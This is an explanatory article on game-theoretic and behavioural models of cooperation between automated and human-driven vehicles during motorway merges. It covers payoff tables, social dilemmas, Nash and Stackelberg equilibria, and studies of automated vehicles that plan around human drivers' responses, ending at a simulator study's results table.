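# Game-theoretic and behavioural models of cooperation between automated and human-driven vehicles

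## Lane changes, traffic data and the basic games

In mixed traffic, automated vehicles (AVs), whose driving systems choose their speed and path, share lanes with human-driven vehicles (HDVs), whose drivers choose both. Models of cooperation in mixed traffic describe how it is decided which vehicle goes first. Most of these models concern lane changes. Merging from an on-ramp is the clearest case, because the joining driver must change lanes before the ramp ends.

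### One merge in numbers

Suppose a car is on an on-ramp at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with 100 metres of ramp left, so its driver has five seconds to merge. This car is the active vehicle, the one that asks for space. In the lane it is merging into, two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with 45 metres of clear road between them. The one in front is the lead vehicle, and the one behind is the passive vehicle (many papers call it the lag vehicle), which can make room or refuse. Each car is 5 metres long.

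The gap is the clear road between the lead and passive vehicles. Here it is 45 metres, or 1.8 seconds at the passive vehicle's speed of 25 m/s. Time headway runs from front bumper to front bumper, so it also includes a car's length. That makes the distance 50 metres and the time headway 2.0 seconds.

The active vehicle now moves into the middle of the gap, still at 20 m/s, with 20 metres free at each end. The passive vehicle's headway drops at once from 2.0 seconds to 1.0, and the passive vehicle is closing on the active vehicle at 5 m/s. Time-to-collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they close, so here it is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds. The active vehicle has no time-to-collision with the lead vehicle because the lead vehicle is pulling away.

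Four seconds is enough if either driver acts. If the passive driver brakes at a gentle 1.25 m/s², the two speeds match after four seconds with 10 metres to spare. The active driver could achieve the same by accelerating at that rate. One of them has to make up the 5 m/s difference, but each would usually prefer the other to do it. The passive driver can also speed up before the lane change and close the gap.

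### What the rules leave to drivers

Traffic law only partly settles how drivers should merge. Under rule 259 in The Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, drivers joining a British motorway should give priority to traffic already on it, match its speed to fit in, and not cross any solid white line that separates the lanes. This sets a default order, but not how large a gap is large enough or whether a motorway driver should ease off for someone who is running out of slip road. Illinois sets no order where a junction has lanes for merging traffic. The Illinois General Assembly's *Merging traffic* section requires each converging driver to adjust speed and lateral position to avoid a collision. New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, advises drivers to merge "like a zip" where two lanes become one, with one vehicle from each lane in turn. A model that fits merging behaviour in one of these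 places may well predict it poorly in another.

Drivers settle the remainder by signalling, mostly through how the car moves. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, report a 2025 study by Felbel and colleagues that collected drivers' verbal accounts of motorway lane changes. Of the cues in these accounts, 42% were movement along or across the lane, 45% were context such as the spacing of vehicles, and 13% were explicit signals such as the indicator. Ehrhardt (2025), in *Please let me merge*, a thesis on motorway slip roads, explains that movement counts as implicit communication because it also has an ordinary driving purpose. A driver who brakes early may mean it as an invitation, but other people can't tell whether it is one. In slow city traffic people also use eye contact and gestures, but on a slip road they have little besides speed and position.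 *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023) points out that when the main lane is too full to enter, the joining vehicle has to negotiate for space, and the timing of its indicator and its sideways position in the lane become part of the request.

An AV with nobody at the wheel cannot make eye contact or wave, and it may also misread people's cues. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction, describes AVs at American four-way intersections that stop, take a very long time to decide, and then sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, which makes them stop again. Brown and two colleagues had earlier studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social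 interactions* describes one clip in which two parents at the kerb wave an AV on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds and pulls away just as the family starts to cross. Because people chose which videos to post, the footage cannot show how often this happens.

*Pride and Prejudice* (2026), a paper on communication during lane changes, warns that human drivers may exploit an AV's caution and bully it. A driver who can count on the other vehicle to give way has little reason to make room for it. This is an argument about strategy, and game theory is the usual way to make such arguments exact.

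### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Many merging models represent only one driver's decisions at a time. In a gap acceptance model, for instance, the joining driver compares each gap with the smallest one he or she would accept, and the decisions of the driver behind are not modelled. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, a 2024 paper, sorts merging models into five classes, of which the game-theoretic class combines several drivers' decisions in a single model. The paper criticises game-theoretic models for treating people as rational maximisers who do not communicate. However, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and colleagues (2025), in *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, built a game that includes communication. The joining vehicle first chooses whether to indicate or to force its way in, and an attentive driver who sees the indicator can then allow or block the move.

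A game has players, actions and payoffs. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, match terms from traffic engineering with terms from game theory. A car together with its driver is one player, and the payoff is whatever objective governs the control of the vehicle. A payoff table lists what each player gets from every combination of actions. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, give vehicle A's payoffs for a merge in which A can yield or accelerate and vehicle B can merge early or late. If B merges early, A gets 2 for yielding and 1 for accelerating. If B merges late, A gets 5 for yielding and 3 for accelerating. A gets more by yielding whatever B does, so yielding is A's dominant strategy. Lin and Tian call dominant strategies rare in realistic traffic.

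When the best action depends on what the other driver does, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the active driver chooses action a and the passive driver chooses action b, their payoffs are U(a, b) and V(a, b) respectively. The pair (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if U(a, b) ≥ U(a′, b) for every other action a′ available to the active driver, and V(a, b) ≥ V(a, b′) for every other action b′ available to the passive driver. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one.

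A player who picks one action for certain is using a pure strategy. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability.

### Cooperation, defection and the social dilemma

The simplest games that can represent a merge offer each driver two actions, cooperate and defect. Each study decides for itself which driving behaviour counts as which. Four letters then stand for the payoffs, with the active driver's first in each cell:

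| | Passive driver cooperates | Passive driver defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Active driver cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Active driver defects** | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates, and S is the "sucker's payoff" that the cooperator then gets. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a game a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

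1. R > P: both do better by cooperating than by defecting.
2. R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation yields more in total than one driver exploiting the other.
4. T > R or P > S, or both.

Without the third condition, two drivers who met often could do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The fourth gives drivers a reason to defect, which can be greed or fear. Greed (T > R) means that defecting against a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Fear (P > S) means that a driver who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) attributes the third condition to the group and the other three to the individual.

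Greed and fear, alone or together, give three named games. The payoffs below are the ones Leibo and colleagues use.

| Game | Ordering | R, T, S, P | Reason to defect | Equilibria in pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 4, 0, 1 | greed and fear | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 4, 3, 0, 1 | fear | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 3, 4, 1, 0 | greed | one cooperates, the other defects (either way round) |

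Lane changing can create a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) describes simulations by Tanimoto and colleagues in which drivers who stayed in lane counted as cooperators and drivers who changed lanes to get ahead counted as defectors. The payoff was the average speed of each type. The dilemma appeared at moderate traffic densities, presumably because changing lanes gains little on an empty road or in a jam. With the payoffs in the table, a driver who changes lanes gets 4 instead of 3 when others keep their lane, and 1 instead of 0 when others change lanes too. Everyone therefore changes lanes and gets 1, although everyone would get 3 if they all kept their lane.

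In a Stag Hunt, cooperation depends more on trusting the other driver than on resisting a temptation to defect. Suppose the passive driver can open a gap or hold speed, and the active driver can commit to a smooth merge or hang back. Both prefer the smooth merge, but the passive driver brakes for nothing if the gap goes unused, and committing to a gap that stays shut is alarming. Bitar and colleagues describe a similar failure at a T-junction, where the main-road driver yields, the other does not go, and both lose time. Suppose a driver's payoff is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only the other does, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only that driver does. If the other driver cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from defecting, so cooperating is better only when p is above one half. A driver who cannot tell whether a hesitant AV will take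 the gap will estimate a lower p.

When two cars reach the end of the ramp side by side, the merge is a game of Chicken. Easing off is cooperation and holding speed is defection. Each driver would rather hold speed while the other gives way, but giving way alone is better than both holding speed, which forces them to collide or brake hard. Besides its two pure equilibria, the game has a mixed one. If the other driver eases off with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p for easing off and 4p for holding speed, and the two are equal at p = ½. Both drivers then hold speed in a quarter of encounters, and the average payoff is 2. SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a university teaching page, treats such probabilities as shares of a population, so that half the drivers always ease off and half never do.

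A small change in payoffs can turn one game into another. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) holds R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0 and varies T, the temptation payoff. The game is a Stag Hunt when T is below 3 and a Prisoner's Dilemma when T is above 3. On the road, T might rise because the queue behind the lead vehicle got longer, even though the drivers themselves haven't changed.

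The symmetric table gives both drivers the same payoffs, but in a merge their stakes differ. The active driver is about to run out of road, while the passive driver stands to lose a second or two, so each needs a separate R, T, S and P. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the conditions to separate payoffs and requires that greed hold for both players or that fear hold for both. Chung and colleagues test each driver separately, so a lane change can be a dilemma for one and not for the other. If only the joining driver has any reason to defect, the merge is a dilemma for that driver under Chung and colleagues' test but does not meet the stricter conditions in *Fairness over Equality*.

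Leibo and colleagues make a more basic criticism of two-by-two tables, which leave out that real choices take time, that cooperation comes in degrees, and that each player partly sees what the other is starting to do. All of this applies to the five seconds on the ramp, when a passive driver can open half a gap, watch the active vehicle drift towards the line, and then open the rest.

### Where the evidence comes from

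Cameras above a road record every vehicle on a stretch of it. The best-known dataset of this kind, NGSIM, comes from American roads in the mid-2000s, so it shows only human drivers merging with each other. To study encounters with AVs, researchers use recordings from the AVs' own sensors. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, gives positions and speeds ten times a second in 20-second segments, but only for vehicles within sensor range, and Chung and colleagues caution that it contains inaccuracies. Neither kind of recording includes payoffs, so researchers have to infer what drivers wanted from what they did.

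Experiments offer more control. In a driving simulator, every participant can face the same cut-in (a lane change that ends directly in front of them) without risk of injury. But simulators are less realistic. Lee and Domeyer mention a simulator study in which brief decelerations meant to signal an AV's intention had no effect, perhaps because participants could not perceive them in the simulator. In Wizard-of-Oz studies, a hidden driver operates a car that looks driverless. Test tracks and field trials use real cars but few people. Chung and colleagues cite one experiment with nine drivers and another with 18. Outside researchers also know little about the AVs themselves. Di and Shi noted in 2020 that the private companies developing most AVs are unwilling to reveal how their test fleets make decisions, so academics have to make assumptions about this.

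## Active and passive roles in a merge

Every game-theoretic model of a merge gives two drivers different roles and specifies the actions available to each. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, objected that many studies considered only how through traffic affects the merging car, although the through driver often reacts as well. Kita therefore modelled both drivers' decisions together. The merging driver chooses whether to merge or wait, the through driver chooses whether to give way, and each picks the best action after forecasting the other's.

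Kita classes this as a two-person, non-zero-sum, non-cooperative game. It is non-zero-sum because one driver's loss need not be the other's gain, since a near miss is bad for both. Lin and Tian call a game cooperative when vehicles communicate or coordinate to improve a shared outcome, and non-cooperative when they act independently. By this definition, two strangers on a motorway are playing a non-cooperative game even if both are very courteous.

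In Kita's paper, the through driver gives way by moving to the adjacent lane. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, call the same option yielding, which usually suggests slowing down to open a gap. Slowing down delays the driver somewhat whatever the traffic. Moving over has almost no downside when the next lane is empty, but it may be impossible when that lane is full, and it can shift the conflict to a driver already there.

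Kang and Rakha also reject two of Kita's assumptions. One is perfect information, meaning that all players instantly know their own payoffs and everything that has happened so far. Drivers who rely on eyesight are unlikely to know this much. The other is that both cars hold a constant speed during the merge. At constant speeds, the two cars in the previous section's ramp example would collide, so the passive driver could help only by changing lanes. If the model allows braking, the passive driver can prevent the collision by slowing slightly.

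Kita applied the model to videotaped traffic. *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* gives both drivers mixed strategies, so the same situation can end in a merge one time and a wait the next. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Merging-Giveway Interaction* (Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama, 2002) followed with a model that estimates the two drivers' payoffs jointly, because a video shows only what they did. A merging driver who waits may dislike the gap, or may like it but expect the through driver to hold position. An analyst who looked at the merging driver alone could easily mistake that expectation for dislike of the gap. The Japan Highway Public Corporation supported the data collection, so the estimates presumably describe Japanese motorway drivers.

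### What the passive vehicle can do

Chung and colleagues call the lag vehicle "passive", a slightly unfortunate term because the driver behind the gap has at least as many options as the driver who wants to enter it. They find three sets of options for the lag vehicle in earlier games: yield or not yield; accelerate or yield; and accelerate, decelerate or change lanes.

In Kang and Rakha's model, the passive driver either yields or blocks the merge by reducing the gap. They deliberately left out lane changes, arguing that drivers in the lane nearest the ramp generally move over upstream, when they see a merging vehicle approaching, so that it has nobody to interact with when it arrives. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) model these lane changes in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*. Kang and Rakha's game starts when the merging vehicle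 reaches the beginning of the acceleration lane, so it excludes a driver who moved over 200 metres earlier, even though that driver has given way in Kita's sense.

Modellers also have to assume what each driver wants. Kang and Rakha describe a game by Liu and colleagues in which the merging driver tries to minimise time in the acceleration lane, subject to safety, and the through driver tries to keep a steady speed. Merging drivers did not always behave this way. This may be because merging drivers with nobody ahead of them try to get close to motorway speed, as Kondyli and Elefteriadou found in a study that Kang and Rakha also cite. A driver who stays on the ramp for another two seconds may be building up speed, but in a table with only "merge" and "wait", this would count as yielding to the passive vehicle.

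The models so far assume that each driver knows what the other wants. Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar (2015) drop this assumption in *Modeling Lane-Changing Behavior in a Connected Environment*. Their model covers mandatory lane changes, such as leaving a ramp that is about to end, and discretionary ones, such as moving to a faster lane. A driver in the target lane may not know which kind the other driver is making. The model represents this uncertainty with the Harsanyi transformation, a standard method in game theory. Chance first assigns each driver a type, each driver sees only their own, and both choose according to how likely they think the other's possible types are. Connected vehicles can reduce the uncertainty by exchanging messages with each other or with roadside equipment.

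Later models have built on the same idea. Ali, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A game theory-based approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, model mandatory lane changes by drivers who receive real-time information about the traffic around them. In *Pay to change lanes* (2019), connected vehicles can broadcast their payoffs, so other drivers or vehicles don't have to infer them, but an ordinary HDV cannot broadcast anything. Hayashi and Hato (2025), in *A lane change model under incomplete information game and its control*, focus on the difference in how well automated and manual vehicles perceive the vehicles around them, which also matters in mixed traffic.

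### Role, right of way, order of moves and style

A vehicle's role depends on the geometry of the manoeuvre. The law sets right of way, which can differ between merges even when the roles are the same. On a British motorway the passive vehicle has priority, so a driver who makes room gives up that priority. Where two lanes become one in New Zealand, a passive driver who lets one car in is only following official advice. A model that counts acts of yielding would score the two drivers equally.

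The active and passive roles do not determine the order of moves. The active vehicle starts the lane change, but the passive driver may open or close a gap before the indicator comes on. Kang and Rakha's game has no order of moves, and neither driver knows what the other has chosen. Hayashi and Hato instead use an extensive form, a tree that shows who moves when and what each driver knows at that point. In leader-follower games, covered in the next section, either the active or the passive vehicle may commit first.

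The word "passive" is most misleading when it is taken to describe style, meaning how someone drives. A passive vehicle can have an aggressive driver who speeds up to close the gap, and an active vehicle can have a timid one who lets five good gaps go by. Chung and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of aggressiveness. Some studies count offences such as failing to yield the right of way, ignoring signals or driving too fast for the conditions. Others count lane changes, and some ask people to drive aggressively and let them decide what that means. Counting offences mixes style with law. A British motorway driver who keeps a steady speed beside a ramp has not failed to yield the right of way, however unhelpful this feels to the driver trying to merge.

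### What counts as cooperation

Cooperation has at least three meanings in this literature. In the simplest sense, the passive driver cooperates by yielding. Even this meaning becomes complicated when the active driver's choice also counts. Kang and Rakha give the merging driver three options and classify each pair of choices as follows.

| | Passive driver yields | Passive driver blocks |
|---|---|---|
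| **Active driver changes lanes** | cooperative | non-cooperative |
| **Active driver waits for the passive vehicle to pass** | non-cooperative | cooperative |
| **Active driver overtakes and uses a gap further ahead** | cooperative | neither |

This classification depends on whether the two drivers' plans fit together and has little to do with politeness. Two drivers who both politely hold back are non-cooperative, while a driver who blocks is part of a cooperative pair if the other driver was going to wait anyway.

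Cooperation can also mean a gentle style of driving. Chung and colleagues sort drivers into cooperative and defective groups by measured features of their driving, though they concede that the labels are open to interpretation. They treat a slow lane change at a shallow angle, for example, as a possible sign of a cooperative active driver. They also describe simulations by Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues in which cooperative drivers follow more cautious rules for changing lanes. A driver can be cooperative in this sense without helping anyone, for example by drifting slowly into the space in front of a car that then has to brake.

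The third meaning is a pattern of traffic that benefits everyone, whoever gives way. Ladino and Wang (2020), in *Game Theoretic Lane Change Strategy for Cooperative Vehicles under Perfect Information*, look for the best choices for a whole network of vehicles near a merge. Vehicles on the main road decide whether and when to make a courtesy lane change, and they consider the encounters that may follow in the merging section. On this view, a courtesy that causes more trouble downstream than it saves at the ramp would not be cooperative. *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing* applies a similar standard to discretionary lane changes, where the through driver can yield or accelerate to block. It weighs safety against time saved and finds a "social gap" between what drivers get by acting in their own interest and what they could get by cooperating. Ji, Ramezani and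 Levinson (2023), in *Pricing lane changes*, would charge drivers for risky and aggressive lane changes to bring them closer to the social goal.

### One merge worked in full

A small table with invented payoffs shows how these definitions differ. The active driver either merges or waits, and the passive driver either slows down to yield or keeps speed. Each cell lists the active driver's payoff first.

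| | Passive driver yields | Passive driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Active driver merges** | 3, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Active driver waits** | −1, −1 | 0, 2 |

If the passive driver opens a gap and the active driver merges into it, the active driver gets 3 and the passive driver loses a little time. If the active driver merges while the passive driver keeps speed, one of them has to brake hard or swerve, and both get −10. This outcome is a conflict, but not necessarily a crash. If the active driver waits while the passive driver keeps speed, the passive vehicle goes past and the active driver tries for the next gap. If the active driver waits while the passive driver yields, both have slowed down without a merge taking place. The active driver then gets −1 instead of 0 because the slower passive vehicle takes longer to go past.

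The passive driver also has a decision to make. If the active driver merges, the passive driver gets −1 for yielding and −10 for keeping speed. If the active driver waits, yielding still gives −1 but keeping speed gives 2. The active driver prefers to merge if the passive driver yields (3 versus −1) and to wait if the passive driver keeps speed (0 versus −10). The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria: merge and yield, or wait and keep speed.

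Both equilibria are stable and have a total payoff of 2, so they differ only in who benefits. Right of way can settle which one occurs without lowering that total. If both drivers know that the main road has priority, both expect the active driver to wait, and neither has a reason to deviate. A zip rule would alternate between the equilibria from one pair of vehicles to the next.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let y be the probability that the passive driver yields. The active driver expects 3y − 10(1 − y) = 13y − 10 from merging and −y from waiting. These are equal when 14y = 10, so y = 5/7. Now let m be the probability that the active driver merges. The passive driver gets −1 from yielding, whatever the active driver does, and expects −10m + 2(1 − m) = 2 − 12m from keeping speed. These are equal when m = 1/4.

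A conflict occurs when the active driver merges and the passive driver keeps speed, which has a probability of 1/4 × 2/7 = 1/14, or about 7%. Out of 28 encounters, on average, 2 end in conflict, 5 in a merge into an opened gap, and 6 with the passive vehicle going past at full speed. In the other 15, the most common outcome, both drivers hold back and neither uses the other's concession. The active driver's average payoff is −5/7, which is worse than in either pure equilibrium. The passive driver's is −1, no better than yielding every time.

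Reading these probabilities as a forecast of what drivers do would be unwise, because each player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on the *other* player's payoffs. If the passive vehicle is a loaded truck, for instance, slowing down might reduce its driver's payoff by 4 instead of 1. The active driver's payoffs stay the same, so the truck driver must still yield with probability 5/7 to keep the active driver indifferent. The active driver, however, now merges half the time instead of a quarter, which doubles conflicts to 14%. The model therefore predicts that truck drivers yield just as often as car drivers and that people cut in front of trucks more often than in front of cars. Most people would probably expect both to happen less often with trucks.

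With the same payoffs, whether the game in the table is a social dilemma for the active driver depends on which choices count as cooperative. If waiting and yielding are the cooperative choices, mutual cooperation is the standoff at (−1, −1). An active driver who waits would do better if the passive driver kept speed, so mutual cooperation does not beat cooperating alone, and the game is not a social dilemma for that driver. It fails the same condition for the passive driver, who gets −1 from yielding either way. If the active driver instead cooperates by merging promptly into an opened gap, that driver's R, T, S and P are 3, −1, −10 and 0. These payoffs meet all four conditions for a social dilemma, with fear as the reason to defect. The game still isn't a dilemma for the passive driver, who gets more from keeping speed past a driver who waits (2) than from yielding to one who merges (−1).

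The same numbers also cover uncertainty about types. The passive driver should yield whenever the chance of a merge is above 1/4. Suppose half the active drivers are near the end of the ramp and will merge if they expect room, while the other half have plenty of ramp left and always wait. A passive driver who cannot tell the two groups apart, and who expects the first to merge, faces a 50% chance of a merge, so always yields and gets −1. A connected passive vehicle that learns the active driver's type can yield to the first group and keep speed past the second, for an average of 0.5. The drivers who wait also gain a little, because the passive vehicle no longer slows down beside them. These gains depend on honest messages, and a driver who was only impatient could gain by falsely reporting that the ramp was about to end.

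### An automated vehicle that always yields

If the passive vehicle is an AV that always yields, the active driver gets 3 from merging and −1 from waiting, so merging is always the best reply. This eliminates both the conflicts and the standoffs.

This is clearly safer than the mixed equilibrium. The active driver's average rises from −5/7 to 3, while the AV gets −1, the same as a human passive driver averaged before. The AV's passengers are worse off only compared with the equilibrium in which the active driver waits, where they would get 2, but they lose out at every merge. An AV that meets a merging driver at each of ten ramps slows down ten times, and none of the ten drivers has any reason to wait for it. *Pride and Prejudice* warned of this kind of exploitation, which can happen here without malice if the driver knows what the AV will do.

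The AV would not have to refuse often to change this, since an active driver who believes that it yields in fewer than five out of seven encounters should wait. But the AV would have to commit to refusing in a way that drivers believe, which is difficult because each refusal risks a payoff of −10. Charging the active driver more than 4 for every merge would make waiting the better choice even if the AV always yields, but both vehicles would then hold back in every encounter. Ji and colleagues' charge applies to risky and aggressive lane changes, which do not include merging into a gap that another vehicle has opened.

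Drivers may also be unable to tell which vehicles are automated. Suppose half of all passive vehicles are AVs that always yield, and they look like any other car. The mixed equilibrium still requires passive vehicles as a whole to yield in 5/7 of encounters. Because the AVs always yield, human passive drivers yield in only 3/7 of theirs, down from 5/7. The overall conflict rate stays at 7%, but every conflict now involves a human passive driver, whose own rate doubles to 14%. Once AVs are more than 5/7 of passive vehicles, merging is always the best choice for the active driver, and the remaining human passive drivers do best to yield too. These figures share the oddity of the truck example, so the exact fractions deserve little trust. The general point, that human drivers can yield less when unrecognised AVs yield more, seems less sensitive to the numbers.

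The same caution has a different effect when the AV is on the ramp. If the AV always waits, the passive driver's best reply is always to keep speed. The AV then gets a payoff of 0 each time, which looks tolerable in the table but stops being tolerable when the AV reaches the end of the ramp.

### Where a one-shot table falls short

A one-shot table cannot represent the end of the ramp, because each driver chooses only once, at the same moment as the other. In Kang and Rakha's model, the two drivers play the same small game repeatedly during one merge, without knowing how many rounds there will be, and their payoffs accumulate. A one-shot model that starts afresh at each instant can switch back and forth between actions when the vehicles are close together and their speeds are similar, because a tiny change in the data changes the best action. Accumulating the payoffs makes the decision more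 stable and can turn a competitive merge into a cooperative one partway through.

Kang and Rakha's model predicted drivers' choices correctly about 86% of the time on recorded American traffic from the NGSIM dataset, and in their simulations the repeated game reproduced merging behaviour better than the one-shot version. The 86% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy in contested merges. Kang and Rakha say that drivers seldom compete for a gap, and they acknowledge that the morning-peak data behind their earlier models covered the possible pairs of actions unevenly, so a model could probably score well by getting the easy merges right.

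Roles can also change during a merge. If the active driver waits, the passive vehicle goes past and becomes the lead vehicle, and the car behind it becomes the new passive vehicle. Kang and Rakha rebuild the game whenever this happens. In Kita's model, a passive driver who gives way by moving into the next lane becomes the active driver there, and another driver has to make room or refuse.

The table leaves out that other road user and everyone behind the passive vehicle. Di and Shi classify mixed traffic by how many vehicles of each kind interact, from one AV and one HDV up to many of both, and a two-by-two table covers only the smallest case. Extra vehicles can change which outcome is best. If the passive driver's slowing makes three followers lose 1 each, the total for merge and yield falls from 2 to −1, while the total for wait and keep speed stays at 2, so yielding is still cooperative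 but makes traffic worse.

The payoff of −10 for a conflict was a guess. Changing it to −100 leaves both pure equilibria the same, but in the mixed equilibrium the active driver then merges with probability 1/34 and the passive driver keeps speed with probability 1/26, so the conflict rate drops from 1 in 14 to 1 in 884. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid guessing by fitting payoffs to data in two nested steps. The inner step finds the Nash equilibrium for a trial set of payoffs, and the outer step adjusts the payoffs to bring the predictions closer to what drivers did. The fitted payoffs are only as good as the assumption that drivers were in equilibrium.

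Models can also be tested with human drivers, but the samples can be tiny. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mandatory lane-changing decision and control method based on game theory*, connected a traffic simulation to a driving simulator and tested their method with three people chosen for their different driving tendencies. They call the study preliminary. With only one driver for each tendency, it cannot separate the effects of a driving style from those of the driver's individual habits.

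## Automated vehicles that plan around a human's response

The merge table in the previous section has two equilibria. Either the merging driver merges and the other yields, or the merging driver waits and the other keeps speed. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium two drivers will reach, but the order of moves can. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to an action, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. An AV that plans as the leader predicts how the other driver would respond to each of its possible moves, then chooses the move that gives it the highest payoff.

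### The advantage of committing first

Suppose the active vehicle leads. As before, U(a, b) and V(a, b) are the payoffs of the active and passive drivers when they choose a and b. The follower's best response to a is

b*(a) = the action b that maximises V(a, b),

and the leader chooses

a* = the action a that maximises U(a, b*(a)).

In a Stackelberg game, the leader's optimisation problem includes the follower's, because the leader expects its own action to change what the follower does, whereas each player in a Nash equilibrium takes the other's action as fixed.

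In the merge table, if the active driver leads and commits to merging, the passive driver sees this and does best to yield, which gives the active driver 3. If the active driver commits to waiting, the passive driver keeps speed and the active driver gets 0. The active driver therefore merges. If the passive driver leads instead, committing to keep speed makes the active driver wait and gives the passive driver 2, while committing to yield gives −1. The passive driver therefore keeps speed. Whichever driver leads gets their preferred equilibrium, and either driver gets 3 more by leading than by following.

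The commitment has to be visible and hard to reverse. An indicator shows only that a driver wants to change lanes, because the driver can cancel it. A driver whose car is already partly over the line is more committed, and so is a passive driver who has closed up behind the lead vehicle and left no gap.

Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, apply a Stackelberg game to a lightly congested highway. Their model's parameters describe a driver's disposition and distinguish aggressiveness from inattentiveness. The distinction matters in a leader-follower game because an aggressive follower may refuse to give way, while an inattentive one may not notice that the leader has committed to a move. They tested the model in simulations of single encounters and in large batches of randomised runs, and they call the assessment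 qualitative. An earlier version by Yoo (2012) was a three-player game. In its simulations of two and five vehicles, different dispositions led to different interactions. Because the modeller chooses the simulated drivers' dispositions, such runs show what the model implies, but not whether people choose this way.

*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020), the companion paper on merging, also considers the traffic behind. A small delay can grow into severe congestion upstream, and Yoo and Langari suggest that certain combinations of driving behaviours, including excessive caution, cause the first disturbance. An overly cautious merge may therefore do as much harm as an aggressive one.

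### Planning through the response

Real merges involve continuous steering and braking, which a two-row payoff table cannot represent. The usual approach is to predict where other cars will go and keep the AV out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue that this makes AVs defensive and hard for other drivers to interpret, and that it ignores how the AV's own movements affect those drivers.

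Solving the whole game would account for that effect, but Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives three reasons not to try: the computation is intractable, the game will usually have many equilibria with no way to tell which one the person has in mind, and people do not make everyday decisions by solving a game. Dragan and her colleagues instead built a planner with four parts, which Sadigh (2017) describes most fully in the doctoral dissertation *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*.

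The model represents the human driver with a reward function learned from one person's driving in a simulator, among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The function scores each moment by a weighted sum of features: distance from the road edge, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and distance from the other car. The model assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's total reward, so one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

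The AV plans a small, fixed number of time steps ahead, carries out only the first step, observes the result and plans again.

The model assumes that the person knows the AV's plan over this horizon, takes it as given and chooses the trajectory that maximises their own reward. If u is the AV's plan and h is the person's, this best response is h*(u) = argmax_h R_H(u, h), where R_H is the person's reward.

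The AV picks the u that maximises its own reward, R_A(u, h*(u)), where h*(u) is the human's response to u. This is the Stackelberg leader's problem again, with trajectories in place of single actions. Sadigh draws this connection herself, and a later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the interaction as a leader–follower game.

Checking every possible trajectory would take too long, so the AV starts with one plan and improves it little by little. For that it needs to know how its reward changes with the plan:

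dR_A/du = ∂R_A/∂u + (∂R_A/∂h)(dh*/du).

The first term is the direct effect of the AV's movement, and the second is the effect that comes through the person's reaction. An AV that treats people as moving obstacles leaves out the second. To find dh*/du, Sadigh uses the fact that the slope of the person's reward, ∂R_H/∂h, is zero at the best response. Differentiating that condition gives

dh*/du = −(∂²R_H/∂h²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂h∂u).

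For a simple scalar example, suppose the AV requests u metres of extra room and the driver behind gives h metres. Let the driver's reward be −h² − (u − h)², which penalises both giving up room and ending up too close. The reward is highest at h = u/2. The formula gives the same result, since the two second derivatives are −4 and 2, and −2/(−4) = ½. In this model, the driver gives half a metre for every metre the AV requests.

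### Steering ten drivers

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people with at least two years' driving experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the AV's reward covered ordinary aims such as avoiding collisions and driving fast. The experimental condition added a reward for having a particular effect on the human driver.

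| Effect rewarded | What the AV did | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | merged in front of the driver | drove significantly slower (p < 0.0001) |
| Driver moves left or right | occupied two of the three lanes | moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001), as intended |
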